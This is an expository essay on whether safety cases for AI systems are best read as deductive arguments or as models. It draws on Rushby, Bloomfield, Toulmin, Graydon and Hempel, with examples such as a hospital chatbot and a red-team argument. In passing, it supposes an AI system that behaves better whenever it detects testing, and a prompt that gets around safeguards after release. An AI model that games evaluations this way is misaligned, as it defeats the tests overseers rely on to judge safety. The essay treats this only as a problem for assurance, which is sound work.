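# Safety Cases for AI Systems: Deductive Arguments or Models?

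## Safety cases, deduction and models

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways for decades, and since 2024 researchers have been working out how to write them for AI systems. Some readers treat the reasoning in a safety case as deduction, in which the conclusion follows from stated premises. Others treat it as a kind of modelling, in which people build a simplified representation of the system and judge whether it is good enough to act on.

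Writers on AI safety cases mostly use the definition from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056, which is reproduced in the ministry's online safety guidance, in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). It defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". So a case for one use in one place does not automatically cover another. An "assurance case" has the same form but can concern any property, such as security.

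### Claims, argument steps and evidence

The computer scientist John Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, breaks an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. A claim states a property of the system. Evidence is what people have observed, measured or documented, such as test results or inspection records. Each step of the argument gives the reason why evidence or lower-level claims justify the claim above them.

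Suppose a hospital ward has a chatbot that answers questions about patients' medication. It runs on one computer with no network access, and the hospital wants to show that patient records will not leak through it. A very small safety case could look like this:

- Claim: no patient records leave the ward through the chatbot.
  - Argument step: records can leave the computer only over a network or on a storage device.
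    - Claim: the computer has no network connection.
      - Argument step: a connection needs a cable or a wireless card, and an inspection would find either one.
        - Evidence: an engineer's inspection report, which records neither.
    - Claim: nobody can copy files from the computer to a storage device.
      - Argument step: copying needs an open port.
        - Evidence: photographs of the sealed ports and a log of monthly checks on the seals.

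Rushby calls a step from claims to a higher claim a "reasoning step", and a step from evidence to a claim an "evidential step". Real safety cases are far larger, and they are not always strictly trees, because one item of evidence can support several claims. Engineers usually draw them in one of two diagram languages, Goal Structuring Notation or Claims-Argument-Evidence.

An explicit argument distinguishes a safety case from older methods of assurance. The guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, for example, list 71 objectives for the most critical software but contain no explanation of why meeting them makes the software good enough, though Rushby suspects that the committee that wrote them had an argument in mind. Whoever writes a safety case may choose the evidence but must then defend that choice.

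### From reactors to frontier AI

The practice of writing safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. A 1957 reactor fire at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Rushby writes that the industry began using safety cases for plant design in the years after the fire, and that they became a legal requirement in 1965. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, still requires an adequate safety case for any operation on a licensed site that may affect safety.

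Other industries took up the idea after accidents of their own. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that the law set safety goals and leave the methods to those who create the risk. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and in 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167. The inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade. The fall is encouraging, but its timing does not show how much of it was due to safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

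Early safety cases were long prose narratives. In the late 1970s, British engineers had to assess a reactor design whose emergency shutdown depended on computers. They had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument linking the evidence to the safety goals. The argument could still be hard to find. Three researchers who studied industrial safety cases in 1995 reported that they always had to annotate and cross-reference the documents to extract it. In response, diagrams and the tree-like layout spread during the 1990s.

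Safety cases reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, in 2024. In March of that year Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, published a detailed framework for arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
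- Control: it could not do so given the restrictions and monitoring around it.
- Trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

In October, Buhl and colleagues described what a safety case for a frontier system would contain and who should review it. The same year, the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) adopted the Ministry of Defence definition and began a research programme on safety cases. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included some form of safety case in their plans for highly capable systems. It also warned that nobody could yet write a full case for systems much more advanced than those of 2024. AISI's index of this work, *Safety Cases*, lists a template for cyber risk from December 2024, followed by sketches on control, alignment through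 debate and safeguards against misuse. The template left out matters such as the developer's safety culture and staff training, and AISI described it as a proof of concept.

Some safety engineers think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the established practice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment, whereas a traditional case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests before release are only one part of the argument. They also found a published AI safety case that gave evidence for a claim about cyberattack but no argument for why that evidence was enough.

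### Deductive and inductive argument

Philosophers use "argument" for a set of premises that someone offers as grounds for a conclusion. In a deductive argument, the premises, if true, are supposed to guarantee the conclusion: Socrates is a man, all men are mortal, so Socrates is mortal. In an inductive argument, the premises only make the conclusion likely: most Greeks eat olives, Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates eats olives. Both examples come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*.

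An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true. A valid argument can still have false premises. For example, "all computers are offline; this is a computer; so this is offline" is valid, but its first premise is false. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true, as in "all humans are mortal; Socrates is a human; so Socrates is mortal".

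The top step of the chatbot case is valid. If records can leave only over a network or on a storage device, and neither route is available, then no records leave. The step from the inspection report to "the computer has no network connection" is inductive, since the engineer may have missed a wireless chip. It becomes deductive if we add the premise that any computer in which this engineer finds no network connection has none. This moves the doubt from the step into the new premise, where a reviewer can see it and argue about it. The standard known as Natural Language Deductivism requires every reasoning step to be made deductive in this way.

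An argument about probability can still be deductive. The encyclopedia gives this example: if it has rained every day this month, then it will probably rain today; it has rained every day this month; so it will probably rain today. The conclusion is only that rain is probable, but it follows with certainty from the premises. Buhl and colleagues use the example of a safety target that requires the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below one in ten million. A claim that a system meets that target could likewise be the conclusion of a valid argument, provided that the premises supply the right numbers.

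Philosophers disagree about how to distinguish the two kinds of argument. Some textbooks classify an argument by what the arguer intends, and others by features of the argument itself. The encyclopedia article ends by recommending that philosophers drop the distinction and ask how well the premises support the conclusion. A reviewer of a safety case can likewise ask whether a conclusion follows without first deciding which kind of argument it is.

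The word "valid" has a looser meaning in the Ministry of Defence definition than in logic. Under ASEMS, a set of safety requirements is valid if it comes from thorough analysis and corresponds to the system "as designed and implemented". A logician would not call a list of requirements valid or invalid. Rushby complains that safety standards give little guidance on how to test whether a case is compelling, comprehensible and valid.

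### Models, target systems and idealisation

A model here is a simplified representation that people use to reason about something else, called the target system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives examples as different as a scale model of a bridge and a pair of equations for predator and prey numbers.

Something can be true of a model but false of its target. For example, engineers who measure the water resistance of a 1:100 scale model of a ship cannot multiply the result by 100 to get the ship's resistance. The relation between the two is complicated, and the engineers have to study it before they can infer anything about the ship from the measurement.

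Models also contain idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods that keep the reasoning manageable. A physicist may treat an ice rink as frictionless although real ice has a little friction. Leaving a detail out of a model, such as the colour of the planets, is not an idealisation because it introduces no falsehood. An idealisation also differs from a rough description, such as the statement that a wall clock's pendulum takes about two seconds to swing, which describes the real pendulum inexactly. A physicist who treats the pendulum's bob as a point and its string as weightless is reasoning about an imaginary pendulum that stands in for the real one.

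The chatbot case can also be read this way. It treats the ward as having only two ways for data to leave, the network and the storage device, and leaves out others, such as a nurse photographing the screen with a phone. This simplification may be enough if the hospital is worried about faulty software sending out thousands of files, but not if it is worried about any single record getting out.

"Model" is an awkward word in this field because AI researchers already use it for other things. It has at least three meanings that a reader of safety cases will come across:

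- The trained network. When AISI writes of "frontier AI models", it means the products that AI companies build. A trained network together with its tools and safeguards is an AI system.
- The picture of the world inside an AI system. Clymer and colleagues discuss arguments that a system would "know", in the sense of representing internally, whether its own actions are safe.
- The assurer's representation of the AI system and its surroundings. This could be a set of threat scenarios, a group of test tasks that stand in for a real attack, or an equation that forecasts how much a system will improve after release.

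Buhl and colleagues use "model" in more than one sense in a single paper, both for the neural network that customers will access online and for the "mathematical models" that a developer might offer as evidence. The question of whether a safety case is a model concerns only the assurer's representation.

### Two readings of the same case

Both readings can fit the same safety case, as in an inability argument of the kind Clymer and colleagues describe. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies. The developers train the system specifically to do these tasks. If it still fails, they conclude that it cannot cause a catastrophe.

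On the deductive reading, such a case is good if the developers have shown that the system meets certain requirements and the conclusion follows from this and the other premises, including the premise that failure at the proxy tasks rules out the strategies. On the modelling reading, the list of strategies and the proxy tasks represent how the system and its attackers would behave, much as the small hull represents the ship, and the case is good if the representation is good enough for the decision at hand. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, so they ask only that it be "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers. A deductivist can add that condition as a premise, while a modeller will see it as a judgement about how closely the red team must resemble real attackers.

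Many practitioners treat a safety case as both a deductive argument and a model. ASEMS requires evidence that the safety requirements have been met, which suits the deductive reading, and evidence that the requirements fit the system as built, which is close to asking whether a representation matches its target. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to check that the lower claims together imply the objective, but admit that developers can rarely prove those claims. Rushby wants the reasoning steps to work like a proof but accepts that people must weigh the evidence. AISI expected the most important details to rest on scientific debate about experiments, however formal the case's structure.

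The choice still affects what reviewers and developers have to do. If the deductive reading is right, a reviewer has to check that the conclusion follows from the premises and that the premises are true. One false premise makes the argument unsound, and the developer has to replace it or show that the conclusion follows without it. If the modelling reading is right, most cases will contain statements that everyone involved knows to be false, and a reviewer who finds one has to work out whether it could change the decision. For a deductivist, the nurse's phone refutes the premise that records can leave the computer only over a network or on a storage device, and the hospital must rewrite that premise or narrow its claim. For a modeller, the hospital can keep its model of the computer as a box with two exits, as long as it uses the model only to decide about software that might send files out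 by itself.

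## The view that a safety case is a deductive argument

The chief defenders of the deductive view are Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer at the consultancy Adelard and at City, University of London. They argue that the reasoning in a finished safety case should have no gaps, so that anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a particular premise. They do not think that anyone can prove an aircraft or an AI system safe the way mathematicians prove a theorem.

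### The requirements pattern

Engineers often argue for safety by listing what could go wrong and dealing with each item in turn. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, takes his example, a control system, from the NASA researcher Michael Holloway. The argument goes like this:

1. The engineers list the hazards, meaning the ways in which the system could cause harm. They find three.
2. They derive a requirement for each hazard. The second hazard could be catastrophic, so they require that its probability be no more than one in a million per year and that the software meet a strict standard of development.
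3. They show that the system meets each requirement. For the second hazard they use fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it.
4. They conclude that the system is acceptably safe.

This argument is not yet valid, because there could be a fourth hazard that nobody thought of. Rushby (2017), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance*, repairs it by adding the completeness premise, which states that the listed hazards are the only ones. The evidence for this premise is the record of which hazard analysis method the engineers used, how carefully they used it, and how well it has worked in the past.

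The requirements need premises of their own. With everything written out, the pattern becomes:

1. The hazards of this system in this setting are H1, H2 and H3, and there are no others.
2. If the system meets requirements R1, R2 and R3, the risk from these hazards, alone and in combination, is acceptable.
3. The system meets R1, R2 and R3.
4. A system is safe enough if the risk from all its hazards is acceptable.
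5. Therefore, this system is safe enough.

Evidence that the software works as intended supports only premise 3, and accidents can happen when premise 3 is true. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) discusses the two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in which flight-control software called MCAS played a part. As far as he knew, the software had met its requirements and the requirements themselves were wrong, so premise 2 was false. He also blames poor hazard assessment for the nuclear meltdown at Fukushima.

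### Natural Language Deductivism

The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the term "natural language deductivism" as a criticism, because she thought deductive logic poorly describes how people ordinarily argue. Rushby and Bloomfield adopt the label "with pride" because they are describing how a safety case should work rather than how people ordinarily argue.

Their version requires reasoning steps, which lead from claims to a higher claim, to be valid. Evidential steps can't meet this requirement because no set of test results logically guarantees that software is correct, so people have to weigh the evidence, with or without probabilities. If the evidence passes the threshold they have chosen for a claim, they use the claim as a premise, as if it were true. The case's conclusion is therefore only as good as these premises, which are plausible but not certain. Rushby calls such an argument "sound",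 in a looser sense than logicians do, when its reasoning steps are valid and its evidence passes the thresholds.

Engineers can sometimes tell from a system's structure that a reasoning step is valid. Suppose a system has to respond within 10 milliseconds and consists of three parts that run one after another. If the parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, and passing data between them takes at most 1, the system meets its limit. Other steps of this kind fail. Rushby points out that an aeroplane is not safe just because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. A developer who splits a claim over the parts of a system therefore has to state the conditions under which the claims about the parts imply the claim about the whole. Logically, these conditions are additional premises, because "assuming A, B implies C" means the same as "A and B together imply C".

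Most writers on safety cases ask for less than deductive validity, letting the lower claims "strongly suggest" the higher one. Rushby objects that a developer who offers such a step must believe some missing assumption would make it valid, because otherwise the step would be a fallacy. If the developer knew the assumption, leaving it out would be irresponsible. So the developer does not know it, and therefore cannot say how big the gap is.

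The last part of this argument overlooks a way to estimate the gap. An engineer may know from long records that a method of hazard analysis misses something in one project out of fifty, without knowing what it will miss next time. Rushby can reply that the records then belong in the safety case, as evidence for a stated premise about the method, which is what he recommends.

He has two further reasons for wanting valid steps. None of the many proposed ways of calculating how strongly a set of claims suggests a conclusion is generally accepted. Loose steps also make it harder to review a case in parts, because a reviewer who sees a gap in one part has to trust that somebody has dealt with it elsewhere.

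Anyone can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". The deductive standard is therefore demanding only because the developer must also give good evidence for each added premise.

### A red-team argument made valid

Take the argument "the AI system passed the red-team tests, so it is safe". For ordinary software, Rushby says that test results count for something only if the testers had a reliable way of judging each result, if the tests covered enough cases, and if the tested software is the software in use. Applied to a chatbot, these conditions turn into premises:

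1. In the red-team tests, the graders recorded no harmful answers.
2. The graders would have recorded any harmful answer that the system gave.
3. The deployed system is the same as the tested one, including its instructions, tools and safeguards.
4. If the system would answer any request in use harmfully, it would have answered at least one request in the tests harmfully.
5. The system will cause serious harm only if it gives harmful answers.
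6. A system that will not cause serious harm is safe.
7. Therefore, the deployed system is safe.

The loose argument contained only the first of these premises. Premise 5 is the completeness premise again, and it is false of a system that can also send emails or run code. Premise 4 covers transfer, the step from how a system behaves in tests to how it will behave in use. No developer could show that this premise is true of a chatbot with millions of users.

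A deductivist would respond by weakening the conclusion. The developer could claim only that the system will answer at most one request in 100,000 harmfully, and replace premise 4 with the premise that the test requests are a random sample of the requests users will send. Enough tests could then support the claim statistically. But attackers look for requests that work instead of sending random ones, so the new premise fails in the situation the red team was meant to study. Rewriting the argument shows a reviewer what to challenge, but it doesn't make the system safer or the evidence stronger.

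Rushby distinguishes two ways such evidence can fall short. Tests always sample a larger space, which he calls "graduated" defeat, and developers can deal with this by running more tests or adding another kind of evidence. "Noetic" defeat removes the value of the evidence altogether, so more tests do not help. This happens, for example, when the graders cannot recognise a harmful answer or the company deploys a different version from the one tested. He requires developers to eliminate every noetic problem and keep the graduated ones small.

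Premise 4 could fall on either side of this line. If the testers tried too few requests, the problem is graduated. If the system behaves better whenever it can tell that someone is testing it, a thousand more tests of the same sort will come out as well as the earlier ones, and the problem is noetic.

### Indefeasible justification and Assurance 2.0

Rushby takes his standard for a finished case from philosophers' work on knowledge. In an example of Bertrand Russell's, a woman looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two. The clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago, so her belief is true only by luck. She has a reason for it, but most people would hesitate to say that she knows the time. Rushby thinks the problem is that she never considered whether the clock was working.

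A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it or the step between them, such as a stopped clock. A belief has an "indefeasible" justification if no new information would make us give it up. Nobody can be sure of that, so Rushby settles for a case in which "we cannot imagine any" such information. Because this standard depends on how good people's imaginations are, he wants reviewers with different points of view to search for defeaters.

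Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, turn these ideas into a method. Developers may use only five kinds of step:

- Concretion supports a vague claim, such as "the system is safe", with a more precise version of it.
- Substitution supports a claim about one description of the system with a claim about another, for example a claim about the design with a claim about the finished code.
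- Decomposition splits a claim over parts, hazards or periods of time.
- Calculation works out a value in a claim from values in lower claims, as with the 10 milliseconds above.
- Evidence incorporation supports a claim about what someone measured with the measurements themselves.

The evidence usually enters in two stages. First, measurements support a claim about "something measured". For aircraft software, this might be that the tests exercised the program's decisions to a set standard. A substitution step then leads from this claim to one about "something useful", such as that the program contains no unreachable code. In AI safety cases, the corresponding claims would be "the graders recorded no harmful answers" and "the system will not give harmful answers in use". Premises 2 to 4 of the red-team argument are the ones needed to get from the first claim to the second.

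Steps usually include a side-claim, a premise meant to guarantee that the other premises imply the conclusion. When a developer splits a safety claim by hazard, the side-claim is that the developer has listed every hazard and considered the hazards both individually and in combination. The developer also writes a justification, often called a warrant, for each step.

Long justifications would obscure the argument, so Bloomfield and Rushby move them into separate documents that they call theories. They explain this with another example of Holloway's, in which a teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants a safety case. Holloway's case is that Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby would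 have road safety experts explain once, in a "theory of driving safety by young men", why these four points matter and whether they are enough, with accident statistics and risk factors. The father's case would refer to the theory and show only that it is credible and applies to Tim. Other parents could use the same theory.

An AI developer would need a comparable theory of how much a given amount of red-teaming, by people of a given skill, reveals about a system's behaviour in use. Such a theory would take years of experience to build. Rushby thinks safety cases written from scratch for a single system are likely to be unreliable, and he wants developers of critical systems to reuse arguments that have worked before, such as the reasoning behind the guidelines for aircraft software. Frontier AI companies have hardly any record of such arguments to draw on.

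In practice Assurance 2.0 is less strict than the word "indefeasible" suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby require deductive steps "whenever possible", and they accept that some doubts will remain. For example, engineers may design a spacecraft to survive two faults because they have good reason to expect no more than two, but a third may still occur. The evaluators then estimate how likely this is and how bad it would be. A case can pass even though everyone involved knows of something that would defeat it, provided that the evaluators judge the risk negligible and record their decision to accept it in a written verdict on whether to deploy the system.

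### A logic for safety arguments

Some logicians want the same rigour as the deductivists but think ordinary deductive logic is the wrong tool. In *Towards Making Safety Case Arguments Explicit, Precise, and Well Founded* (2021), Cassano, Maibaum and Grigorova complain that the notations engineers use for safety cases have no well-founded semantics, that is, no exact rules for what a diagram means or when its argument is a good one. They made the same complaint in *A (Proto) Logical Basis for the Notion of a Structured Argument* (2016).

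Their example is a railway signal. The goal is that if a train is ready to depart, it eventually departs. An engineer might split this into three smaller goals:

- If the train is ready and the signal turns green, the train eventually departs.
- If the train is ready, the signal eventually turns green.
- If the train is ready, it stays ready until it departs.

A diagram in Goal Structuring Notation would show the main goal with three boxes beneath it. Cassano and colleagues object that this divides up a problem but is not yet an argument. The argument would be the derivation: if the train is ready, the signal will at some point turn green; the train will still be ready then, unless it has already left; so it will depart. The notation would allow an engineer to draw three boxes from which the goal does not follow.

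They want a set of formal rules for safety reasoning, modelled on those the logician Gerhard Gentzen devised for mathematical proofs. They consider the classical logic of mathematics unsuitable. Safety arguments rely on expert opinion, which counts as a fallacy in a proof, and on generalising from a sample of tests. New information can also overturn them. In their system, a step may therefore have a rebuttal, a circumstance in which the step no longer holds. In the train argument, the rebuttal is that the driver cannot see the signal. If someone can derive this from the argument's premises, the engineers have to revise or withdraw the argument.

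This means that reviewers of a large system cannot approve its safety case piece by piece and trust the whole. Two arguments may each be free of rebuttals when taken separately, but their premises together may imply a rebuttal to one of them. Rushby wanted valid steps partly because they make piece-by-piece approval possible.

The proposal is far from complete. Cassano and colleagues did not settle on a formal language or a list of rules, and they did not manage to put any real safety argument into their system. They blame this partly on themselves and partly on the "logical havoc" in the examples they examined.

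Rushby's 2020 paper, which appeared in the same book, cites their chapter as an instance of the view that safety arguments are too complex and uncertain to be deductive. Rushby "emphatically" rejects that view. He argues that the purpose of a safety case is to manage complexity and uncertainty, and that his scheme does so by confining the uncertainty to the evidence. They answer that if logic governs the reasoning steps and something else governs the evidence, somebody still has to explain how the two fit together. In Rushby's scheme, the threshold is the only connection. Any claim that passes it becomes a premise, and the logic treats a claim that barely passes the same as one that passes easily.

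### Defeasible arguments and the elimination of doubts

The main alternative among people who think of safety cases as arguments comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958) he held that formal logic is a poor guide to most serious reasoning, and he offered a different layout. His ideas shaped the diagrams that safety engineers use, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) still includes his scheme as a model of inductive argument. Cassano and Maibaum, in *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, apply it to an argument from expert opinion. The same layout fits the red-team argument:

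| Part of the argument | Question it answers | Red-team example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What do we have to go on? | The system passed the red-team tests. |
| Claim | What follows? | The system is safe to deploy. |
| Qualifier | How firmly? | Presumably. |
| Warrant | Why does it follow? | Systems that pass such tests seldom cause harm. |
| Backing | Why believe the warrant? | The record of earlier systems. |
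| Rebuttal | When would it not follow? | Unless the deployed version differs, or attackers find something that the testers missed. |

An argument of this kind is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn the conclusion even though all the data were correct. Suppose someone finds a prompt that gets around the system's safeguards a month after release. In Toulmin's layout, the data are still correct, because the system did pass its tests, and the warrant still holds, because such systems seldom cause harm. But one of the exceptions applies, so the company withdraws the claim. In the deductive version, the same discovery shows that premise 4 was false all along.

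Both sides accept that our knowledge of safety is fallible. Rushby says that only the omniscient know the truth and that people can at best achieve well-justified belief. The two sides disagree about what a developer should commit to in writing. With a defeasible argument, the developer says that the claim holds with certain exceptions and that there may be others. With a deductive argument, the developer says that the listed exceptions are the only ones and "this is where we make our stand". Rushby thinks this commitment makes reviewers more alert and developers more careful. A follower of Toulmin would say that it overstates what anyone knows, which is a serious objection for a new kind of AI system.

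John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed the defeasible approach into a method for safety cases. They build on eliminative induction, an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon, in which people gain confidence in a claim by finding reasons it might be false and ruling them out, rather than by collecting observations that agree with it. In the train example, Cassano and colleagues would reduce the doubt about the signal by arguing separately that the driver can see it. For a chatbot, the developer would list reasons why a good red-team result might be misleading, such as careless graders or testers who had too little time, and investigate each one. Any reasons the developer can't rule out stay in the case as open doubts.

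This method suits AI systems better than the strict standard in one respect, because the developer can report progress without claiming to have thought of everything. But it still has the completeness problem, because ruling out ten reasons for doubt gives little assurance if there is an eleventh that nobody listed. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the method can be effective if people use it with care, but warn that developers could inflate their count of doubts ruled out by listing trivial variations. They would judge a search for defeaters as they judge a hazard analysis, by the quality of the method and the diligence of the people using it.

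In day-to-day work the two approaches are similar. Rushby advises developers to treat their arguments as defeasible while writing them, because early drafts always have gaps. He then wants reviewers to object that a claim is false, that it does not follow, or that the evidence for it is bad. These objections, called defeaters, and the replies to them are kept in the case, but he doesn't insist that every defeater have an answer until the end.

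### Graydon's doubts about formal arguments

If the reasoning steps in a safety case are valid, a computer can check them. In his 2010 paper, Rushby translated Holloway's argument into symbols, and a theorem prover (a program that checks proofs) confirmed it within seconds. The program also listed the assumptions it had used without proof, such as "the hazard analysis is adequate". Rushby hoped that automating the mechanical checking would let reviewers concentrate on judging these assumptions.

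Patrick Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that formalising safety arguments is worth the effort. He searched four digital libraries and found 20 papers, two of them by Rushby, that proposed some kind of formal treatment for safety or security arguments. None offered substantial evidence that it helps. Formal notation also makes the safety case unreadable to some of the people who need it, including managers, operators and many engineers.

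Graydon also does not think that mechanical checking catches the right mistakes. A computer can detect errors in the form of an argument, such as a conclusion that also appears among the premises, but not errors of meaning. Graydon gives a program two true statements, that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, and the program derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. An AI safety case could go wrong in the same way if "harmful" meant one thing to the graders and another in the top claim. Rushby supports mechanical checks by citing a study by Greenwell and colleagues that found errors in real safety cases, but Graydon says those errors were not the kind that such checks can find.

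Rushby concedes part of this, since he presented the idea as speculative and called for experiments to test whether it brings any benefit. Graydon's criticism also applies less strongly to Natural Language Deductivism than to the use of theorem provers, because a developer can write valid steps in plain English. In Assurance 2.0, the logic is so simple that the software for drawing the argument largely prevents formal errors, and people judge everything else.

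Graydon also objects that making a safety argument deductive does not make its conclusion more certain. Engineers usually argue that they have dealt with all the hazards because they looked for hazards properly and dealt with all those they found. Changing the premise to "we found all the hazards" would make this argument valid, but Graydon writes that this "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction". The engineers would have the same evidence as before and be just as likely to have missed a hazard.

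Rushby replies that this "is not a trick". When a step only has to suggest its conclusion, nobody has to justify how close the step comes to guaranteeing it. Once completeness is a premise, the developer has to produce evidence for it, which a reviewer can reject. Graydon is right that the doubt does not shrink, but Rushby claims only that people will examine it more closely. That is a claim about how reviewers behave, and neither of them has tested it.

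Graydon and Rushby also agree more than this exchange suggests about what a reviewer should look at. Graydon describes a householder who looks inside her garage, sees no car, and concludes that none is there. Her argument is good because she searched properly, and he says we should trust it only as far as we trust the search. Likewise, we should trust a list of hazards only as far as we trust the search that produced it. A person can see all of a small garage, and designers of conventional aircraft keep their systems predictable so that they too can check every possibility. Rushby admits that this is much harder with software produced by machine learning, whose inner workings are opaque, and in surroundings that nobody fully understands, such as a busy motorway. He hopes to keep the deductive framework for such systems by gathering some of the evidence, and completing the argument, while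 the systems are running.

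## How philosophers of science say theories apply to real systems

Philosophers of science have argued for about a century over how people use a general theory to predict how a particular thing will behave. In the early and middle twentieth century, the leading account was deductive, meaning that the prediction follows logically from the theory and some facts about the case. Many philosophers now think that scientists apply theories by building models, and some add that the basic laws are strictly true only of the models.

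### Theories as sets of statements

The deductive account comes from the logical empiricists, among them Rudolf Carnap, Ernest Nagel and Hans Reichenbach, who tried to describe scientific knowledge using formal logic. It is also called the syntactic view or the received view, according to the encyclopedia article *Theories and Theoretical Terms*.

On this view a theory is a set of statements of two kinds. The basic laws describe such things as magnetic poles or gravitational forces. Bridging rules connect those terms with words that people already understood before they had the theory, such as "metal bar". Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, gives a simple theory of magnetism as an example. Carl Hempel was himself a leading defender of the deductive account. The reasoning in his example goes like this:

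1. Iron filings are clinging to a metal bar.
2. A bridging rule connects clinging filings with magnets, so the bar is a magnet.
3. By the laws of magnetism, the parts of a magnet are magnets too, and their poles attract or repel each other. So if someone breaks the bar in two, both halves will be magnets.
4. By another bridging rule, if someone then hangs the halves close together on long threads, they will turn until they form a straight line.

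If every step is deductive, the theory leads with certainty from one observable fact to another.

For example, someone hangs a small, heavy weight on a one-metre string to make a pendulum and wants to know its period, the time it takes to swing across and back. One premise is the law of the pendulum, T = 2π√(L/g), where T is the period, L the string's length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The other premises are the initial conditions, the facts about this particular case: L is 1 metre and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. It follows that the period is 2.006 seconds.

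Hempel came to think that even his magnet argument was not deductive. The first problem is step 2. The theory of magnetism does not imply that every bar with filings on it is a magnet, because the bar could be lead covered in glue, or a magnet could be hidden under the table. Concluding that the bar is a magnet is an inductive step, because it means choosing a hypothesis that would explain the filings.

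### Duhem's problem

Suppose a student builds the pendulum, pulls the bob 20 degrees to one side, lets go and measures a period of 2.02 seconds. The argument was valid, so if its conclusion is false, at least one premise is false too, but the student can't tell which one from logic alone. The string could be about 1.4 centimetres longer than assumed. The stopwatch could be running fast. Gravity could be weaker than 9.81 m/s², although it isn't weak enough anywhere on the Earth's surface to explain the whole difference. The law could also be wrong, and here it is, because it holds only for small swings.

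The physicist Pierre Duhem concluded that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself. A scientist who deduces a prediction from one hypothesis also relies on many others, about the instruments and the surroundings, and a failed prediction counts against the whole group. In the nineteenth century, for example, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers could have rejected the theory, but they dropped the assumption that they knew every planet pulling on Uranus, and the discovery of Neptune proved them right.

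Scientists can often find the faulty premise by testing the premises separately. The student can measure the string again, or release the bob from 5 degrees. If the period falls to 2.007 seconds at the smaller angle, the wide swing caused the discrepancy. These tests also have background assumptions, but the student may have much better reason to trust a ruler than the law at 20 degrees.

### Hempel's provisos

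Step 4 of the magnet argument can fail even if the laws and all the measurements are correct. In a strong outside magnetic field the two halves will hang parallel to each other, and a draught will keep them from lining up. Step 3 can fail in the same way, since a magnet that breaks at a high temperature may lose its magnetism. To predict anything, a scientist has to assume that nothing like this is happening. Hempel calls such an assumption a "proviso". It is essential to the inference, but people usually leave it unstated.

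His clearest example is a double star. An astronomer who knows the masses, positions and velocities of the two stars can use Newton's laws to work out where they will be next year. The calculation depends on the proviso that no force affects the stars except their gravitational pull on each other. This rules out the pull of other stars, magnetism, friction and the pressure of light, as well as any "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences".

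Hempel describes provisos as "assumptions of completeness". The astronomer's list of influences must actually be complete. Using all the available information isn't enough, because an unknown third star would still spoil the prediction. Rushby's completeness premise about hazards has the same form.

Duhem argued that a scientist needs many hypotheses together to deduce a prediction. Hempel made the stronger claim that even a complete theory, with all its laws and bridging rules, usually implies no prediction about observable events, because it does not include the proviso that no other factors affect the outcome. A theory of gravitation, for example, gives the strength of one force but does not specify whether other forces are present. An observation therefore can't strictly refute a theory, since the proviso might have been false.

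Carnap had suggested solving this problem by letting the bridging rules hold only with some probability. Filings would then cling to a magnet in most cases, and the exceptions would not contradict the rules. Hempel replies that the theory of magnetism contains no such probabilities. It does not cover how often a draught or a stray magnet disturbs an experiment.

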